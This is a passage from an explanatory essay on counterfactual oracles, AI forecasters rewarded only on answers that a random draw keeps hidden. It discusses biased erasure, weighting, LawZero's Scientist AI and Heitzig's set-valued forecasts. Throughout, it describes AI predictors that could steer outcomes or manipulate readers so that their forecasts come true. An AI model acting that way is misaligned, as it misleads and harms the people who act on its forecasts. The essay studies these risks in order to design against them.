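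Coin-only reward doesn't solve the problem of operators overriding the coin. If people read an answer that the coin selected for hiding, scoring it would reward self-fulfilling predictions, but leaving it out makes the sample unrepresentative. If worried operators override the coin in 80% of emergencies and those answers are left out, the oracle still puts the chance of an emergency at about a fifth of its true value. To prevent this, designers would have to make the coin's decision binding.

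A low coin rate also gives the oracle few emergencies to train on. When ε is 0.001, the coin selects an average of one emergency in a million episodes, and there is a 37% chance that it selects none.

### Weighting each score

Coin-only reward throws away information. With ε at 0.001, a million episodes contain 1,000 hidden emergencies, and the coin would have selected only about one of them. Inverse-probability weighting, the method Stripe uses for the payments it releases, keeps them all by dividing each score by the chance of erasure under that episode's conditions. Emergencies always hide the answer, so their scores get a weight of 1. Normal weeks hide it one time in a thousand, so their scores get a weight of 1,000. The 999 hidden normal weeks then stand for 999,000, and the weighted average output is

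(1,000 × 1 × 40 + 999 × 1,000 × 100) / (1,000 × 1 + 999 × 1,000) = 99.94.

Without the weights, the average is 70.0. The weighted average is also steadier than the average from coin-only reward. In a typical record of a million episodes, the weighted average differs from the true value by about 0.002, and the coin-only average by about 0.06.

Statisticians often judge weights by the effective sample size, which *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) calculates as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the factory's 1,999 hidden episodes are equivalent to about 1,001 equally weighted ones. That figure is too low here, because the formula uses only the weights and not the outcomes, and in this example output differs between emergencies and normal weeks but doesn't vary within either group.

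Mistakes in the log are a more serious problem. If staff record an emergency as a normal week, it gets a weight of 1,000 instead of 1. Mislabelling one emergency in a hundred lowers the forecast to 99.3, and mislabelling one in ten lowers it to 94.5. Weighting requires designers to recognise every condition that affects both erasure and the outcome, and to know how likely erasure is under each, whereas coin-only reward requires only an accurate record of their own coin.

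Weighting also requires positivity. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) notes that no weights can help when the groups being compared do not overlap at all.

Probabilities close to zero cause a different problem. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) shows how a single unusual case can receive an extremely large weight and make the estimate unstable. Suppose erasure happens in only one emergency in 100,000. A record of a million episodes then has about a 99% chance of containing no hidden emergency, in which case the average is 100. If it does contain one, that week gets a weight of 100,000 and pulls the average down to about 94.5. One remedy the tutorial describes is to narrow the question to cases where both outcomes are reasonably likely. For the factory, this would mean labelling the forecast as one for normal weeks only,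 which would be honest but would give people no help with emergencies.

### A coin that nobody can predict or influence

Both repairs depend on a fair coin. A computer can get unpredictable numbers from its hardware. The Linux manual, which Dowd quotes in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, describes a generator that collects "environmental noise from device drivers and other sources" and estimates how much randomness it has collected. The generator should run on a separate machine, because an oracle's computations could affect device timing on the computer it uses.

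Companies that share a coin may not trust one another to flip it. *An Unbiassable Random Oracle for Blockchains* (Roscoe, Antonino and Lawrence, 2023) describes a method that needs no trusted party. (Its "random oracle" is a source of random numbers, not a system that answers questions.) No feasible group of dishonest participants can meaningfully bias the result, whether by acting or by failing to act. Protection against failure to act matters because a participant who disliked the likely result could otherwise spoil the draw by refusing to take part.

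The system should seal the answer before the draw, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the answer that would no longer match if anyone changed the answer. The system has to add random characters to the answer before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the answer were a whole-number percentage, anyone could find it by computing the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched.

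Better randomness stops the oracle from foreseeing or influencing the coin, but on its own it leaves the factory oracle still answering 94.5, because emergencies still hide answers. Changing the source of randomness can also introduce a new fault. If the random number arrives over a network that fails in every emergency, and the system treats a missing number as "not selected", then under coin-only reward the oracle is never rewarded in an emergency, and it answers 100. Drawing the number in advance on an isolated device and keeping it sealed until the oracle has answered avoids this fault.

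### Hiding more answers

Designers who cannot distinguish the coin's erasures from others can still make the others a smaller share of the total by raising ε. Reducing the factory's error to about 1 this way means people lose about 460 more answers in every 10,000, and reducing it to 0.1 means they lose more than a third of their answers.

With coin-only reward, the erasure rate no longer affects the bias, but it still determines how quickly the oracle learns about rare conditions. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions a year, about ten of them during emergencies. A rate of 0.01 selects an emergency question about once in ten years. A rate of 0.1 selects about one a year, but erases another 900 answers annually. A higher rate also makes it less plausible to the oracle that an erased answer is part of a test.

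Some lost answers matter more than others. If people can still read forecasts in a crisis, an erasure rate of 0.1 leaves them without a forecast in a tenth of crises. Operators would be tempted to override the coin at those times, so too high a rate could bring back the bias it was supposed to reduce. It seems better to first separate the coin's erasures from the rest, and then raise the rate only as far as the oracle needs to learn.

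### Comparing hidden and read episodes

Designers can test for non-random erasure by comparing the recorded conditions of hidden and read episodes. Among 10,000 questions at a coin rate of 0.01, about 110 answers stay hidden, 10 of them in emergencies, while the 9,890 read episodes include no emergencies. If erasure were unrelated to emergencies, the hidden group would contain 0.11 emergencies on average, and the chance of finding even two would be about 1 in 200, so finding ten is overwhelming evidence of a connection.

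Counting erasures is a much weaker test than checking each one against a log of coin flips. The coin alone would hide about 100 answers, give or take 10, so a total of 110 looks unremarkable. But if the system logs each flip, designers can match every hidden answer to its flip and find the ten extra erasures immediately, even if they don't know what caused them.

The comparison is also better at detecting too many emergencies among the hidden answers than too few. If operators override the coin in every emergency, none of the roughly 100 answers that stay hidden comes from an emergency. A fair coin would usually produce the same result, since it would select only 0.1 emergencies on average. People would have to ask about 300,000 questions before the absence of hidden emergencies became suspicious. The coin's log again works better, because it shows each override as an answer that the coin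 selected but somebody read.

Designers should compare only conditions recorded before anyone could read the answer, since readers may change them afterwards. If designers compare 100 conditions and flag any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect about five false alarms even when erasure is random.

Comparing hidden and read episodes misses any conditions that nobody recorded. The episodes might match on date, topic, staffing and power supply, and still differ in whether the factory had phoned the operators with bad news. A binding random draw balances such conditions on average, even if nobody knows about them, so a record of the draw is more useful than a long list of recorded conditions.

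### Hiding answers only inside a model

In Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, screens go blank only inside the system's learned model of the world. The system therefore has no coin to foresee or influence, and real users get all their answers. For the factory, the system would answer 99.94 if its model were right about how often emergencies happen and what people do without a forecast.

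But the bias can return through the model. Suppose real screens have only ever gone blank in emergencies, so output was 40 in every blank-screen week on record. A model that had learned only this correlation would forecast 40, while one that had learned that power failures cause both the blank screens and the low output would forecast 99.94. Even a few erasures decided by a coin flip would help the system learn the difference, because they would produce blank screens in normal weeks.

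Holtman judges the learned model by how closely it matches the real world, without reference to any reward. Designers can check that match for ordinary events, but to check it for blank screens, they need actual blank screens to compare the model with.

If people can read and edit a model's contents, they can also change its starting state. Holtman suggests doing this for safety, for example by adding a barrier around the computer that runs the system. Designers could also do it to switch off every company's oracle in the model, which would otherwise require rival companies to share a coin flip. The forecast would then depend on how well the model predicts a situation that has never occurred.

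### Training without feedback from deployed answers

The research organisation LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, a system that needs no hidden episodes. Its central component is the predictor that Bengio and colleagues analyse. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical overview of the system.

The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Software first labels each record as either a fact, such as a measurement, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. A web page that calls the Earth flat is recorded as evidence that someone wrote those words. The predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all the records.

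LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a self-fulfilling prediction to a Brazilian footballer who forecasts a defeat and then loses on purpose. Its remedy is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. The predictor gets no feedback on how its released forecasts turned out, so it cannot learn from such feedback to make them come true. Developers may later add those outcomes to a larger dataset, but only as ordinary records for a new round of training.

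Bengio and colleagues express this requirement as a symmetry. If one swaps futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, while leaving the past alone, training should behave in the corresponding way. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and the released forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards, say, 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it towards −5. It can still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues add that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

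The predictor must also treat the release of its own answer as an intervention. When it supposes that no answer is released, it may revise its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. In the factory, it must therefore not take a missing answer as a sign that the power has failed.

This rule will matter in practice because the Scientist AI's own safety check withholds some answers, and not at random. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives it a 55% chance of working, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. In later datasets, the missing answers would mainly be those to dangerous questions, just as the factory's hidden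 episodes contain too many emergencies. An earlier account of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, assigns a similar check to a second copy of the AI, which cannot alter the first copy's prediction.

The Scientist AI therefore has to get right the effect of answers it did not give. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training it only on questions about how likely the event would be if the answer given were q. They concede that "accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals remains an open problem". It is difficult because the data shows only what happened after the answer people received, not what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which a prediction can affect the outcome and adding the results to the data. If developers chose the predictions in those situations at random, this would be the same kind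 of experiment as a counterfactual oracle's coin toss, with lower stakes.

The safety argument also differs. A counterfactual oracle is supposed to be honest because dishonesty would lower its reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They prove that the probability of getting one is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any level of training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof assumes that such a limit exists.

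Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R should be small by imagining a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and real mistakes would not be independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate psychological harm, could produce thousands of mistakes. They reply that widespread errors would tend to raise the training loss, which would put the predictor in a different group. That seems right for crude flaws, but less so for a flaw that affects only rare questions with little data. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, although finding many dangerous predictors at one level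 of loss would show that R is not small.

By default, the Scientist AI also answers a different question from a counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues want each released forecast to remain correct after people read it. In the chip market, the system would announce the self-fulfilling price of 150, while a counterfactual oracle would announce 100. If several forecasts would remain correct, software outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. People can still ask what the price would be if no prediction were released.

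### Heitzig's objection and set-valued answers

Heitzig also prefers forecasts that stay accurate after people read them, because a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation its readers are not in. For the startup, that forecast is 0.4, but the chance of success is about 0.31 once people have read it. If an oracle instead picked one of the self-fulfilling values, 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, its choice would determine the founder's chance of success.

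Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers act on the whole set, on any part of it, or as if they had received no answer. Requiring only that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it would be too weak. Both {0.1} and {0.9} meet that requirement, though they have nothing in common, and so does the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1".

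One can build such a set step by step. With no answer, the chance is 0.4, so 0.4 goes in. If people act on 0.4, the chance becomes 0.31, so that goes in too. The next step adds the results of acting on 0.31 alone and on both values together, and so on. Because enlarging the set can add possible reactions but never remove any, the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest set that contains exactly its own consequences. The oracle reports that set, so it has no choice about what to report.

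For the startup, the smallest set fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and also includes scattered points up to 0.40. If the answer has to be a single interval, it runs from 0.1 to 0.4. This interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts at 0.4 and never rises past the tipping point at 0.8. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

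The choice between these versions affects the startup's chance of success. In Heitzig's model, people respond to the middle of the range, and a wide range also pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. By his formula, the chance of success is about 0.22 if people read "0.1 to 0.4" and about 0.41 if they read "0.1 to 0.9". Both answers are correct in his sense, and he calls the choice between them "a real modelling decision". His method leaves that decision to whoever writes the rule instead of the oracle, which is safer, but the rule is still not neutral for the founder.

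The method doesn't avoid the problem of biased erasure either. The set always contains the forecast for the case with no answer, so the oracle still has to estimate that forecast. Suppose it learns from the factory's record at a coin rate of 0.01. Output averages 94.5 in weeks without an answer and 100 in weeks with one, because every emergency hides the answer. An oracle that mistook this difference for an effect of reading would report "94.5 to 100", and the managers would conclude that forecasts raise output. Reading has no effect in this factory, so an oracle with correct estimates would report the single value 99.94. Heitzig lists a related unsolved problem, which is how to estimate reactions to reports the oracle doesn't make, since only the report it makes is followed by an outcome.

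### Why people might want the unread forecast anyway

A forecast that stays correct after people read it can be a poor guide to action. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of failing if nobody gets a warning, and engineers respond in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of p reduces the chance to 0.6 × (1 − p). The only forecast that stays correct is 37.5%. If the oracle instead announces the unread forecast of 60%, the engineers work harder and the chance falls to 24%, so the dam is safer even though the forecast was wrong. People downstream, however, need to know the 24% figure to decide whether to evacuate.

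A forecaster's accuracy on answers that people have read can also overstate its skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly faced Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, after an AI had predicted their choice. When the AI consistently predicted two boxes, people's behaviour shifted to match and its accuracy rose. Its record would have suggested that it was getting better, although it did not update its predictions during the task. When it consistently predicted one box, its accuracy changed little. An abstract game is also very different from a market or a flood. Still, a forecaster scored only on unread answers could not have improved its record in this way.

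The alternatives also use a forecast of what happens if no one reads an answer. The Scientist AI's safety check compares releasing an answer with releasing nothing, and Heitzig's set starts from the case with no answer. An error in that forecast would affect both.

People who also need to know the forecast's effect could ask for two numbers. The founder's would be 0.4 if nobody reads a forecast and 0.31 if people read "0.4". The coin makes it safe to score the first number. Scoring the second on forecasts the oracle chose itself would bring back the motive to manipulate readers. Designers could remove that motive by sometimes publishing a random number and scoring the oracle on how well it predicts the reaction, but few founders would agree to have a random number announced to their investors.
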